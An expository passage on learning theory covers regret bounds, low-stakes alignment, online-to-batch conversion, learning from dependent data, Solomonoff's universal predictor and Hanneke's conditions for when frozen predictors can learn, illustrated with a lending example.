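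Dai still worried about systems that learn from human feedback. They could make the mistakes their regret bound still allowed at any time after deployment, and people might be too slow to correct them. Christiano agreed that this could happen, as it could with any machine learning system. He thought it more likely than not that his approach, if it worked at all, could reduce the human's role to answering small questions or remove it altogether.

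A predictor with a good total score can also fail on the predictions that matter most. *Online guarantees and AI control* describes a predictor that does at least as well as a human overall, but partly by predicting some trivial detail that looks random to people. If it gets 1,000 more of these trivial predictions right than the human does, it can miss 1,000 important predictions that the human gets right and still match the human's total. Christiano suggests enlarging the comparison class to include simple modifications of the predictor, such as a person who consults it but relies on ordinary judgement for important decisions. That person would beat the predictor by 1,000 answers, so a regret bound below 1,000 against the larger class would rule this failure out.

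Christiano later set out more exactly when a long-run average is enough. In *Low stakes alignment* he requires that no small number of decisions matters much and that retraining continues. Let $\rho$ be the most that a single decision can cost, and let $k$ be the number of steps between collecting data and using a model trained on them. The goal is for the system's total utility to fall short of that of an aligned model, one that acts as its users intend, by an amount of order

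$$\rho\,k\sqrt{T}.$$

The average shortfall per step is then of order $\rho k/\sqrt T$. If retraining takes 100 times as long, the system needs 10,000 times as many steps to reach the same average. A frozen model never benefits from new data, so no finite $k$ describes it and the formula gives no bound. The low-stakes case also excludes failures that later correction can't undo. Even with continued retraining, Christiano can derive the bound only for convex losses, where training can't get stuck in a local minimum worse than the global one. He expects something similar for neural networks but acknowledges that it is hard to prove.

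### Turning an online learner into a frozen predictor

If the data are i.i.d., an online guarantee carries over to a frozen predictor through a method called online-to-batch conversion. *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids* (2026) credits Littlestone and Warmuth with an early version for learners that make a finite number of mistakes, and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues with the general framework.

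The developer runs an online learner once through $T$ training examples and saves the predictor $f_t$ that exists just before the learner sees each example $t$. For each new input, the frozen predictor uses one of these saved versions, chosen at random. It is more common to average the versions, as *Optimistic Online-to-Batch Conversions for Accelerated Convergence and Universality* (2025) describes. For convex losses, the average does at least as well as the random choice.

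The proof is short. The learner built $f_t$ from earlier examples only, so example $t$ is a fresh test of it, and the expected loss on that example equals the expected risk of $f_t$. Let $h^*$ be the predictor with the lowest risk in the comparison class. By the definition of regret, the learner's average loss is at most that of $h^*$ plus $\text{Regret}_T/T$, and the expected average loss of $h^*$ is its risk. Therefore

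$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}R(f_t)\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell\big(f_t(X_t),Y_t\big)\Big]\le R(h^*)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}_T]}{T}.$$

The left-hand side is the expected risk of a saved version chosen at random. *Exploiting Smoothness in Statistical Learning, Sequential Prediction, and Stochastic Optimization* (Mahdavi, 2014) defines a predictor's excess risk as the difference between its risk and the lowest risk in the class. So the expected excess risk of this frozen predictor is at most the expected regret per training example.

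Quantifying this requires a method that works when no candidate is perfect. The Hedge algorithm gives each candidate the weight $e^{-\eta L_i}$, where $L_i$ is the candidate's total loss so far and $\eta$ is a positive number that the developer chooses. It then picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to its weight. Hedge lowers a candidate's weight gradually as its losses add up, whereas the halving algorithm removes a candidate after one mistake.

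The bound on Hedge's regret comes from the sum of the weights, which starts at $N$. Suppose each loss lies between 0 and 1, and let $q_t$ be Hedge's expected loss at step $t$. The inequality that Hoeffding proved for a single example shows that step $t$ multiplies the sum by at most $e^{-\eta q_t+\eta^2/8}$. If $L$ is Hedge's total expected loss, the sum after $T$ steps is at most $Ne^{-\eta L+\eta^2T/8}$. It is also at least as large as the weight of the best candidate, $e^{-\eta L^*}$. Taking logarithms gives

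$$L-L^*\le\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, where it equals $\sqrt{(T\ln N)/2}$.

With $N=1{,}000$ candidates and $T=10{,}000$ examples, the regret is at most about 186, or 1.9 percentage points per example. If the best of a lender's 1,000 models has a risk of 7.5%, the frozen predictor's expected risk is at most 9.4%. If one of the models were perfect, the halving algorithm would make at most nine mistakes on the 10,000 examples, and the expected risk would be at most 0.09%.

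The 1.9 points are an average over possible training sets. A bound that holds with 95% confidence adds 2.7 points for sampling error, for a total of 4.6. The union bound gives the same figure for choosing the model with the lowest training error, so the conversion doesn't weaken the guarantee here. It can give a looser bound in other problems. According to *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids*, applying it to an exponential-weights method for logistic regression leaves an unnecessary logarithmic factor in the bound.

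The guarantee covers the saved versions taken together, and the last one can be much worse than the rest. For example, a learner could use a worthless predictor at every step whose number is a perfect square. This adds at most 100 mistakes over 10,000 steps, or one percentage point to the average error rate. But 10,000 is a perfect square, so a developer who froze the version from that step would get a worthless predictor.

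In the switch example, what remains of the guarantee depends heavily on the order of the data. Suppose the learner trains on 500 steps drawn at random from all 1,024, each with its correct label, and then faces more random draws. The halving algorithm still makes at most ten mistakes in training, so the saved versions have an average expected risk of at most $10/500$, or 2%. If it instead trains on the first 500 steps in order, it may make no mistakes and still have 524 candidates left.

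### Data that depend on the past

The conversion requires example $t$ to be a fresh test of $f_t$, which it isn't if examples depend on one another, because $f_t$ was trained on examples related to it. Instead of independence, recent versions require the source to be stationary, or at least to settle towards a fixed distribution, and to be mixing, meaning that the influence of the past fades with time.

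Abélès and colleagues measure the fading with a number $\phi_d$. Whatever happened up to $d$ steps ago, a predictor's expected loss on the current example is at most $\phi_d$ below its long-run risk. The learner in their proof works with a delay of $d$ steps, so each example is almost fresh when it arrives. They use this learner, which nobody has to run, to bound the gap between risk and training error for any offline learning algorithm.

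The same delay repairs the online-to-batch conversion, and the expected excess risk is then at most

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}_{d,T}]}{T}+\phi_d,$$

where $\text{Regret}_{d,T}$ is the regret with a delay of $d$. A longer delay reduces $\phi_d$ but increases the regret. Suppose $\phi_d=e^{-d/5}$ and the lender again has 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples. With a delay of 25 steps, running 25 copies of Hedge raises the regret term from 1.9 to 9.3 points, and $\phi_{25}$ adds 0.7. The excess risk is then at most about ten points. The regret term is as large as it would be with only 400 independent examples.

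An older technique, which Yu introduced in 1994, uses only examples far enough apart to be nearly independent. *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) shows that i.i.d. bounds then apply, with a small extra chance of failure. If dependence falls at the same rate as before, taking every sixtieth example leaves 166 out of 10,000, and the extra chance of failure is about 0.1%.

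For a lender, the effective sample can be far smaller than the number of loans. Suppose the economy is always in either a boom or a slump and has a 5% chance of switching each month. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a standard result that dependence in such processes shrinks by a constant factor at each step. Here the factor is 0.9 a month, so the influence of the current state takes 44 months to fall to 1%. Ten years of records cover fewer than three such periods, so even a million loans from those years would be weak evidence of how borrowers fare across booms and slumps in general.

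Chatterjee, Mukherjee and Sethi (2024), in *Generalization Bounds for Dependent Data using Online-to-Batch Conversion*, avoid the delay by requiring the online learner to be stable, so that its choices change little from one step to the next. They prove that Hedge's weighting method meets this requirement. They also need the loss to change smoothly with the data and the predictor. Each team describes the other's assumptions as stronger than its own. Abélès and colleagues require only expected losses to settle down, while Chatterjee and colleagues require the whole distribution to do so. But Abélès and colleagues need this to happen after every possible history, while one of the conditions Chatterjee and colleagues use allows rare exceptions.

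Either way, we have to know that the source is mixing. Chatterjee and colleagues note that there is no practical way to establish this for an unknown process without knowing more about its structure. In the switch example, the first 500 labels are identical to those from an i.i.d. source that always produces 0.

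## Does Solomonoff's universal predictor avoid the problem?

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor whose total error stays finite over an infinite sequence, provided some computer program could calculate the source's probabilities. The source doesn't have to be i.i.d., stationary or mixing, so the data may drift, switch or depend on their whole past. But the guarantee holds only while the predictor keeps reading the data, and it doesn't limit when the errors occur.

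### A weighted mixture of programs

Suppose the data are a sequence of 0s and 1s. Each candidate is a program that takes the symbols so far and returns a probability for the next one. Solomonoff's predictor, $M$, uses all such programs and gives more weight to shorter ones. The length in bits of the shortest program for a source $\nu$ is its Kolmogorov complexity, $K(\nu)$. That program's starting weight is $2^{-K(\nu)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, traces the scheme to Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the data and to Occam's razor, which favours the simplest.

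After each symbol, Bayes' rule multiplies a program's weight by the probability that the program gave to that symbol. The next prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions. Here is how three programs, with invented lengths, fare after ten 0s:

| Program | Length (bits) | Starting weight | Weight after ten 0s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Fair coin | 4 | 1/16 | 1/16,384 |
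| Ten 0s, then 1s forever | 8 | 1/256 | 1/256 |

If these were the only programs, the mixture would give a 1 about a 3% chance at step 11, almost all of it from the last program. A 0 at step 11 would eliminate that program and cut the chance of a 1 at step 12 to about 0.01%. A 1 would instead eliminate "always 0" and leave the last program with 99% of the weight.

Write $\nu(x)$ for the probability that a source $\nu$ gives to a sequence that begins with $x$. Then

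$$M(x)=\sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x),\qquad M(1\mid x)=\frac{M(x1)}{M(x)}.$$

The full sum also includes programs that may stall without producing a next symbol, because no algorithm can filter them all out. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* obtains practically the same predictor by feeding coin flips to a universal computer as its program. The probability of $x$ is then the chance that the output begins with $x$. Short programs count for more because the flips produce a particular program of $\ell$ bits with probability $2^{-\ell}$.

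### Why the total error is finite

Suppose the data come from a source $\mu$. The sum that defines $M$ has no negative terms, and one of them belongs to $\mu$, so for every sequence $x$

$$M(x)\ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x).$$

Hutter calls this property dominance. It means that $M$ can never consider a sequence much less likely than the true source does.

The next step measures error by log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to the symbol that occurred. A predictor's probabilities for successive symbols multiply to give its probability for the whole sequence, so its log-losses add up. After $n$ symbols, the total log-loss of $M$ exceeds that of the true source by

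$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln\frac{\mu(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{M(x_t\mid x_{<t})}=\ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{M(x_{1:n})}\le K(\mu)\ln 2,$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the symbols before step $t$ and $x_{1:n}$ for the first $n$ symbols.

Finally, Pinsker's inequality converts log-loss into squared error. If the true probability of a 1 is $p$ and the predictor gives $q$, the expected excess log-loss on that symbol is at least $2(p-q)^2$. Adding over all steps and dividing by two gives

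$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(M(1\mid x_{<t})-\mu(1\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\le\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu).$$

For a source with a 1,000-bit description, the total expected squared error is at most about 347 over infinite time. On average, the predictor's probability is therefore wrong by 0.1 or more on at most about 34,700 steps. If the source is deterministic, the predictor gives the wrong symbol the higher probability at most 1,000 times, because each mistake at least halves $M(x)$, which can't fall below $2^{-1000}$. The halving algorithm's mistake bound uses the same argument with equal weights.

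For random sources, the predictor may keep making unavoidable mistakes. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, proved that it makes finitely many mistakes whenever a predictor that knew the true probabilities would also make finitely many. The squared-error bound is an average over the sequences that a source can produce. It implies that the predictor converges to the true probabilities with probability one, but the predictor can fail to converge on exceptional sequences. Saarinen (2025), in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, extends earlier proofs of such failures from fair coin flips to a wider class of sources.

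The same reasoning covers inputs paired with answers. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, proves a version of the bound that allows inputs from any source, provided that one program gives the probability of each answer from its input. The bound would still hold if a lender's applicants changed completely. But the proof assumes the learner updates on every past answer, so the lender would still have to find out how each loan turned out.

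### Doubt that keeps returning

Suppose every symbol is 0. After $n$ zeros, a program that predicts a 1 next needs a description of $n$ to know when to produce it. The shortest such program has about $K(n)$ bits, where $K(n)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs the number $n$. The program "always 0" has a fixed length and keeps its full weight. As Hutter shows for the mirror image, a sequence of 1s, the chance that the predictor gives to a change is therefore

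$$M(1\mid 0^n)\approx 2^{-K(n)},$$

up to a constant factor that depends on the programming language.

For most $n$ this chance is at most about $1/n$, but some large numbers have short descriptions. Suppose $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, takes 12 bits to describe, and a patternless number of similar size takes 28. The predictor then considers a 1 about 65,000 times as likely after $2^{20}$ zeros as after the patternless number. The chance also rises at a billion, at $10^{100}$ and at every other step whose number has a short description. Hutter admits that this looks odd but doesn't find it absurd, since people did anticipate major software failures on 1 January 2000.

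The spikes have a finite sum, and they shrink over time because only finitely many numbers have descriptions of any given length. But no computable formula can show how quickly they shrink. Suppose $g(n)$ is a computable rate that decreases to zero, and let $n_k$ be the first step at which $g$ is below $2^{-k}$. Anyone who has $g$ and $k$ can calculate $n_k$, so describing $n_k$ takes only about $2\log_2 k$ bits plus a constant. The predictor therefore gives a 1 a probability of at least $1/k^2$ at that step, up to a constant factor. Ignoring that factor, the probability for $k=100$ is at least one in 10,000, while $g$ is below one in $10^{30}$. However slowly $g$ falls, the probability of a 1 exceeds it infinitely often.

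Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, attribute this limitation to the predictor's universality, which rules out useful statements about accuracy at a particular step. For i.i.d. data, by contrast, the typical error after $n$ examples is of order $1/\sqrt n$. Hutter likewise warns that the bound on total error suits an online setting and guarantees nothing about the next symbol after a fixed number of observations.

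### Two ways to stop

A developer could stop Solomonoff's predictor from learning by giving it no symbols after the first $n$. It would then have to forecast the entire future from those $n$ symbols. The total bound would no longer apply, because it assumes that the predictor has seen every earlier symbol before each prediction.

The predictor still has a guarantee in the limit. On a sequence of zeros, $M(0^n)$ falls as $n$ grows, but never below the starting weight of "always 0". It therefore levels off at a positive number, and the ratio $M(0^{n+m})/M(0^n)$ approaches 1 however large $m$ is. This ratio is the probability, after $n$ zeros, that the next $m$ symbols will all be 0. So if the developer stops training late enough, the forecast is accurate for every later step. Hutter gives the corresponding result for random sources: the forecast approaches the one the true source would give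 from the same $n$ symbols. Even the true source's forecast may be vague. If the economy switches at random between booms and slumps, someone who knows the true probabilities still can't predict whether there will be a slump in 20 years' time.

No procedure can reliably identify a safe time to stop. Suppose a stopping rule stops after $n$ symbols when every symbol is zero. It will also stop after $n$ symbols on a source that produces $n$ zeros and then only 1s, because the two sequences are identical up to that point. If $n$ is large, the frozen forecast assigns 1 a very low probability at every later step, so its total error is infinite. This source needn't be complicated, because a program can find $n$ by running the stopping rule on zeros.

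A developer could instead fix the predictor's program but let it keep reading new symbols. The whole bound still holds in this case, because $M$ is a single function from past symbols to a probability, the same at the first step as at the millionth. The changing weights are only a way of calculating its output. $M$ counts as a frozen predictor because its parameters never change, but it still learns from the correct answers in its input.

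However, the predictor must have access to the full history. Suppose a source repeats a cycle of 999 zeros and a 1, and the predictor can read only the last 100 symbols. It sees 100 zeros before the 1 and also before most of the 0s, so it can't tell when the 1 is coming and must keep making errors in every cycle. The developer also can't keep only the program with the most weight. After 500 zeros that program could well be "always 0", which would never recover if the source switched at step 501.

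Chernov and colleagues estimate how much error remains for a predictor that keeps reading. After it has seen $n$ symbols $x$, the remaining error is at most of order $K(\mu\mid x)+K(n)$, where $K(\mu\mid x)$ is the number of extra bits needed to describe the source to someone who already has $x$. In their example, every symbol is the same picture of 512 by 512 pixels. If the picture has no pattern, describing it takes about 6.3 million bits, so the original bound allows millions of errors. After one picture, the new bound allows only a small constant number. But a developer would have to know the true source to calculate $K(\mu\mid x)$.

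### Learners that make finitely many errors

In *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?*, Lu (2023) asks whether a physicist searching for a law of nature could make only finitely many errors. Nature fixes one true hypothesis from a known class. For each input, the learner predicts a yes-or-no answer and then sees the correct one. The number of errors may depend on the true hypothesis, but it must be finite however Nature picks the inputs.

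If the hypotheses can be put in a numbered list, the learner can always use the first one that fits all the answers so far. Each error rules out at least one hypothesis, so if the true one is 40th on the list, the learner makes at most 39 errors. For example, suppose borrowers repay exactly when their income is at or above some cut-off, and the cut-off is a ratio of two whole numbers. All such ratios can be listed, so the learner makes only finitely many errors.

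A learner doesn't always need a list of the hypotheses. Lu's presentation of the result uses the example of hypotheses that each answer "yes" for exactly one real number and "no" for all others. There are too many real numbers to list, but a learner that answers "no" until it is wrong makes at most one error, because that error reveals the number.

By Lu's theorem, the exact condition is that the class is a union of parts $H_1, H_2, \ldots$, each with a finite Littlestone dimension. This dimension is the smallest number of errors that a learner can guarantee for every hypothesis in the part. Write $d_n$ for the dimension of $H_n$. The learner runs the best algorithm for every part side by side, scores the $n$th as $n$ plus its errors so far, and follows the one with the lowest score. If the true hypothesis is in $H_k$, that part's score never exceeds $d_k+k$. The learner therefore never follows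 an algorithm numbered above $d_k+k$, and it drops any other once its score exceeds that value. It makes at most $(d_k+k)^2$ errors, or 169 if $k=3$ and $d_k=10$.

Conversely, if some learner makes finitely many errors on every hypothesis, grouping the hypotheses by their error limits produces parts of the required kind. Income cut-offs that can be any real number don't meet the condition. No matter how we divide them into a list of parts, at least one part contains infinitely many cut-offs, and Nature can force any number of errors by choosing incomes between the cut-offs that are still possible.

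The learner may not know when it has made its last error, because the limit on its errors depends on the true hypothesis. In the lending example, infinitely many fractions fit any finite set of answers. If the learner's current cut-off is $40,000 and the true one is slightly higher, it will be wrong about the next applicant whose income falls between the two. The learner might already have the right cut-off, but it cannot confirm this from any finite record of successes.

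The problem remains even when an online learner is known to make at most one error. That limit still holds in the earlier example if the sequence might never switch from 0 to 1, but after a million zeros there is no way to know whether the error is still to come.

### How much applies to real learners

Nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor, because it isn't computable, and no computable predictor could match its guarantee. For any computable predictor, a short program can run that predictor and always output the symbol to which it assigns the lower probability. The predictor is then off by at least 0.5 at every step, even though the source has a short description. Developers can approximate $M$ by running more programs for longer, but in general they can't tell how close the approximation is.

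The language in which the programs are written also matters. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that "zeros, then ones" is simpler than "always 0" in some artificial languages. A predictor based on such a language may predict a 1 after a long run of zeros. The usual reply is that predictors based on different languages converge as they receive more data. If a 1,000-bit program can translate one language into another, changing the language adds at most 347 to the bound on total squared error. But in a short dataset, that addition could be large enough to allow every prediction to be wrong. Two developers who use different languages and stop training after the same 500 zeros could get opposite forecasts. Neth adds that computable approximations don't always converge, so someone who defends the theory by pointing to approximations can't also rely on eventual agreement.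 Hutter addresses the problem of short datasets by including existing scientific knowledge in the data, which makes the sequence long enough for the choice of language to matter less.

Because of these objections, we can't assume that practical systems share either the finite total error of Solomonoff's predictor or its endless spikes of uncertainty. Bushnaq gives a computable version that considers only programs within fixed limits on length, memory and running time. Its total log-loss in bits exceeds that of any program on the list by at most that program's description length. It is still impractical, since there are about $10^{301}$ programs of 1,000 bits. Making the predictor computable also doesn't determine when the errors occur. In the 1,024-step switch example, the frozen learner failed even though the list of candidates was finite and easy to compute.

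Stronger assumptions can provide a usable rate. Suppose the lender's applicants are i.i.d. and the lender freezes its cut-off after $n$ answered applications. It can misjudge the next applicant only if that applicant's income is closer to the true cut-off than every earlier income on the same side. Each of the $n+1$ applicants is equally likely to be the closest on a given side, so the chance of an error is at most $2/(n+1)$. With 1,000 answered applications, this bound is about 0.2%, and it stays the same for every later applicant from the same source. The lender still doesn't know whether it has made its last error, but it has a limit on how often to expect further errors.

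For a sequence of 0s and 1s, the simplest narrow class treats each symbol as the toss of a coin with an unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the chance of a 1 after $n$ zeros is $1/(n+2)$, which is Laplace's rule of succession. This chance falls steadily, with no spikes at round numbers, and is about 0.2% after 500 zeros. Hutter shows that putting half the starting weight on a coin that always lands the same way reduces the chance to $1/(n+2)^2$, or about one in 250,000 after 500 zeros.

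These rates depend on the coin model being right. If the sequence switches permanently from 0 to 1 at step 501, a learner using Laplace's rule keeps favouring 0 for about 500 more steps, even though it receives every correct answer. If this sequence has a 40-bit description, Solomonoff's predictor makes at most 40 mistakes in total, provided it keeps receiving the correct answers.

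## Which data sources allow a frozen predictor to succeed in the long run?

The error bound for income cut-offs assumes i.i.d. applicants, and Laplace's rule assumes a coin with a fixed bias. Hanneke instead asks how little a learner has to assume. Anyone who sets out to learn from a data source already assumes that learning from it is possible, since no method will help if it isn't. Hanneke calls this an optimist's decision theory. He therefore asks which sources make learning possible, and whether a single learning rule can succeed on all of them.

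In this theory the correct answer to each input $x$ is $f^*(x)$, where $f^*$ is a target function that never changes. The learner doesn't know the target, which can be any (measurable) function of the input. A learning rule is universally consistent under a data source if, for every target, its average future loss goes to zero as the training set grows. For a frozen predictor $f_n$ trained on $n$ examples, this means that with probability one

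$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\;\limsup_{m\to\infty}\;\frac1m\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+m}\ell\big(f_n(X_t),f^*(X_t)\big)=0.$$

The inner limit is the loss of one frozen predictor over an endless period of use. The outer limit is taken over predictors frozen later and later. Unless stated otherwise, losses have a fixed maximum.

### The condition for frozen predictors

Write $\hat\mu(A)$ for the long-run share of inputs that fall in a region $A$. If the share never settles, $\hat\mu(A)$ is the highest level it keeps returning to. Now take any sequence of regions $A_1\supseteq A_2\supseteq\cdots$, each inside the last, such that no input belongs to all of them. Hanneke's Condition 1 requires that

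$$\lim_{k\to\infty}\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\mu(A_k)\big]=0.$$

For example, let $A_k$ contain all incomes above $k$ dollars. Every income is finite, so none belongs to every $A_k$. If applicants' incomes fluctuate around a stable level, the long-run share above $k$ dollars goes to zero as $k$ grows, as the condition requires. But if inflation raises incomes without limit, almost all applicants will eventually earn more than $k$ dollars, whatever $k$ is, so the long-run share is 1 for every $k$ and the condition fails. It can also fail when inputs stay within a fixed range. If the inputs are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, all but finitely many lie between 0 and $1/k$, so the long-run share in that interval is 1 for every $k$.

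Condition 1 has an equivalent form that makes its link to learning clearer. It requires that, however we divide the possible inputs into a finite or infinite list of cells, the long-run share of inputs in cells that contain none of the first $n$ examples goes to zero as $n$ grows.

Learning requires this condition. Suppose that for some division, the share of later inputs that fall in cells with no training examples stays at 20% however long training lasts, and that a fair coin toss decides the correct answer in each cell. The training examples contain no information about the cells they missed, so any predictor gets half of the inputs in those cells wrong on average, for an error rate of 10%. At least one outcome of the coin tosses must be as bad as the average or worse, and that outcome is a fixed target on which the learning rule fails. A self-adaptive learner needs the condition too,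 because the later inputs contain no information about the coin tosses.

The condition is also sufficient. Hanneke proves that, when it holds, a single numbered list contains simple functions as close as desired to every possible target. For numerical inputs, each function takes finitely many values, each on a region built from finitely many intervals. The learner picks the function with the lowest training error from the first few on the list, and considers more functions as examples accumulate. If it adds them slowly enough, training error remains a reliable estimate of future error. A function's running average error may never converge, so the learner scores each function by the highest value this average reaches over a late stretch of training.

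All stationary sources meet Condition 1, no matter how strongly their examples depend on one another. By Birkhoff's ergodic theorem, the share of a stationary source's inputs that fall in any given region converges to a limit. The expected value of this limit is the probability that the first input falls in the region, and this probability goes to zero as the regions shrink to the empty set.

Any source with finitely many possible inputs also qualifies, even if it isn't stationary. For such a source, a sequence of regions that shrinks to nothing becomes empty after finitely many steps. If a lender sorts applicants into 1,000 profiles, and the profile determines who repays, repayment is learnable even in an economy whose booms and slumps keep getting longer.

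### A source that only online learners can handle

An online learner can succeed under a weaker condition. For every division of the inputs into a list of cells, the number of cells visited in the first $T$ steps must grow more slowly than $T$:

$$\frac{1}{T}\,\#\{k: X_t\in A_k\text{ for some }t\le T\}\;\to\;0.$$

Hanneke proved that online learning requires this condition and later offered $1,000 for a proof or disproof that the condition is enough. Blanchard (2022) proved that it is enough in *Universal Online Learning*.

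In the simplest case, each cell has a single correct answer. An online learner may be wrong on its first visit to a cell, but it then sees the answer and can reuse it. A frozen predictor may be wrong on every visit to a cell that training missed.

Suppose the input equals $i$ from step $2^i$ to step $2^{i+1}-1$, so it is 0 at step 1, 1 at steps 2 and 3, and 2 at steps 4 to 7. A lender would see inputs like this if it sold one loan product at a time and kept each on sale twice as long as the last. Suppose also that each input has a fixed yes-or-no answer, chosen by a coin toss.

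The memorisation rule repeats the answer recorded for any input that has appeared before, and gives a default answer to any new input. The first million steps contain only 20 different inputs, from 0 to 19, so an online learner that memorises makes at most 20 errors in those steps. The number of different inputs grows like $\log_2 T$, which is slow enough to meet the condition for online learning.

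A learner frozen after 1,000 steps has trained only on inputs 0 to 9, none of which appears after step 1,023. The remaining 998,977 of the first million inputs were not in its training data, and it has an even chance of being wrong on each. Training for a million steps only postpones the problem to step 1,048,576, when input 20 arrives. A self-adaptive learner would detect that the input had changed but would never learn the correct answer for the new one.

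The source violates Condition 1 because, for every $k$, all the data eventually falls in $\{k,k+1,k+2,\ldots\}$. Hanneke uses such a source to prove that, whenever there are infinitely many possible inputs, some sources allow online learning but neither of the other two kinds of learning. A source that instead produced a new input at every step would visit $T$ cells in $T$ steps, which would make online learning impossible too.

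### Can one rule work for every learnable source?

The offline rule used to prove that Condition 1 is sufficient has to lengthen its list of functions at a pace that suits the source, which a developer can't choose without knowing the source. Hanneke found that a self-adaptive learner can set the list's length from the new inputs, and that one such rule works wherever self-adaptive learning is possible.

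The rule works because a learner can measure how often two functions disagree without knowing the correct answers. Suppose two candidates disagree on 1% of the training inputs but on 30% of the inputs up to some later date. For yes-or-no answers, one of them must be wrong wherever they disagree, so at least one has an error rate of 15% or more. The learner could not have detected such a large difference from their training errors. It therefore goes back to a shorter list of candidates, whose rates of disagreement with each other have stayed close to their training levels.

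New inputs can only shorten the list, and it always contains at least one function, so its length must eventually stop changing. From then on, the self-adaptive learner uses one frozen predictor, which the later inputs helped it choose.

No offline rule can do the same if the inputs can be any real number. Hanneke's proof constructs a source to defeat whichever rule the developer has chosen. In a simplified version, most inputs at first repeat one familiar number, whose answer is 1, while one input in every $k$ is a fresh random number with the answer 0. There are then two cases:

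- If the rule never comes to predict 0 for a sizeable share of fresh numbers, the source continues in the same way forever. The rule keeps getting a fixed share of inputs wrong.
- If the rule does come to predict 0 for them after $n$ examples, the source switches to fresh numbers with the answer 1 and continues until step $n^2$. These soon outnumber everything before them. The source then repeats the process with a larger $k$.

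For both sources, one fixed target can produce all the answers, because random draws from a continuous range practically never repeat a number. Both sources also satisfy Condition 1, so a rule designed for either source would succeed on that source. But the training records look the same up to step $n$, and an offline rule has no other information.

Hanneke's full proof shows that this can happen even when the inputs are drawn independently and the share of inputs in every region converges. The difficulty arises because the distribution changes from one draw to the next. It disappears if the possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, and memorisation then works offline on every learnable source.

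Familiar methods can fail on sources that are easy to learn. The nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new input the answer of the closest training input, is universally consistent for i.i.d. data. In Hanneke's example, the source produces numbers between 0 and 1 in ever longer stages. In each stage, most inputs are random numbers from one half of the range and have the answer 1. The rest are evenly spaced numbers from the other half and have the answer 0. The halves swap roles in the next stage.

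Suppose training ends after a stage in which the left half received the evenly spaced numbers. The rule now predicts 0 almost everywhere on the left. The next stage consists mostly of random numbers from the left half, whose answer is 1, so the rule gets nearly all of them wrong. A predictor that always answered 1 would have had a long-run error rate of zero, because the evenly spaced numbers make up a vanishing share of the data.

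Blanchard showed that the nearest-neighbour rule can also fail online, because a few unrepresentative examples may be the nearest neighbours of many later inputs. Deleting each example after it has been used twice as a nearest neighbour fixes this. The modified rule succeeds on every source that allows online learning. This result settled a second question, for which Hanneke had offered $5,000.

### Why no test can show that a source is learnable

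When there are infinitely many possible inputs, a developer cannot reliably check on past data whether a source satisfies Condition 1 before freezing a predictor. Hanneke proved that no statistical test has, for every source, a probability of being correct that approaches 1 as data accumulate.

For any proposed test, there is a source that makes it fail by alternating between two phases. The source repeats one fixed input until the test is more likely than not to output "learnable", then produces a new input at every step until the test is more likely than not to output "unlearnable", and then returns to the fixed input. If the test's output eventually stops changing, the source stays in its current phase forever and the output is wrong. If the output keeps changing, the test never settles on one. The same argument rules out a test for online learnability.

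This means that a lender cannot establish from any amount of past data that future applicants will resemble past ones closely enough. The lender can establish this only from knowledge of how applicants arise.

### What the theory leaves out

The theorem guarantees success only after enough training, and it does not bound how much training that is. Suppose a lender's first million applicants are all salaried and all later ones are self-employed. This source is learnable because it has only two possible inputs, but enough training here means more than a million examples. A predictor frozen earlier could be wrong about every self-employed applicant.

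Hanneke showed that if the loss from a single error can be arbitrarily large, all three protocols need the same, much stricter condition. Blanchard, Cosson and Hanneke (2022), in *Universal Online Learning with Unbounded Losses*, proved that this condition is equivalent to having only finitely many different inputs. Otherwise, some targets can make the loss on each new input larger than the last, and one error at step $t$ with a loss of $t$ brings the average loss to at least 1. Even i.i.d. incomes fail this condition if they can take any value in a range. When the condition holds, memorisation is enough, because the learner makes only finitely many errors.

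The theory also assumes that the target is fixed, which excludes concept shift, and that it has no noise. The second assumption doesn't hold exactly in lending, because two borrowers with identical applications may repay differently. No predictor can then have zero loss, and the best a learner can do is reach the lowest achievable risk.

### Noisy answers and ergodic sources

The main negative result for noisy data concerns ergodic sources. A stationary source is ergodic if a single endless record is enough to determine all its long-run averages. An economy that has a 5% chance each month of switching between boom and slump is ergodic. An economy would be stationary but not ergodic if a coin toss at the start put it in a boom or a slump forever, because no record would show both states.

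In 1999 Nobel proved that no learning rule is consistent for every stationary ergodic source of inputs and noisy answers. Hanneke reports this result and partly bases the argument against a universal offline rule on Nobel's proof. Hanneke's argument uses sources that are not stationary, so it leaves open whether one offline rule could handle every stationary source with a fixed, noiseless target.

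Online learners do better than frozen predictors on stationary ergodic sources. *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (Hanneke and Wang, 2025) cites 1990s work by Morvai, Györfi and their colleagues, who found online rules that are consistent on such sources in general.

Nobel's result is less discouraging for a developer who only wants the best predictor from a limited class. According to Hanneke and Wang, Adams and Nobel proved in 2010 that, for a class of finite VC dimension, training error converges to risk uniformly across the class on every stationary ergodic source. So a developer who trains on enough data and freezes the predictor with the lowest training error will get one about as good as the best in the class, even if the answers are noisy. The theorem gives no bound on how much data this takes.

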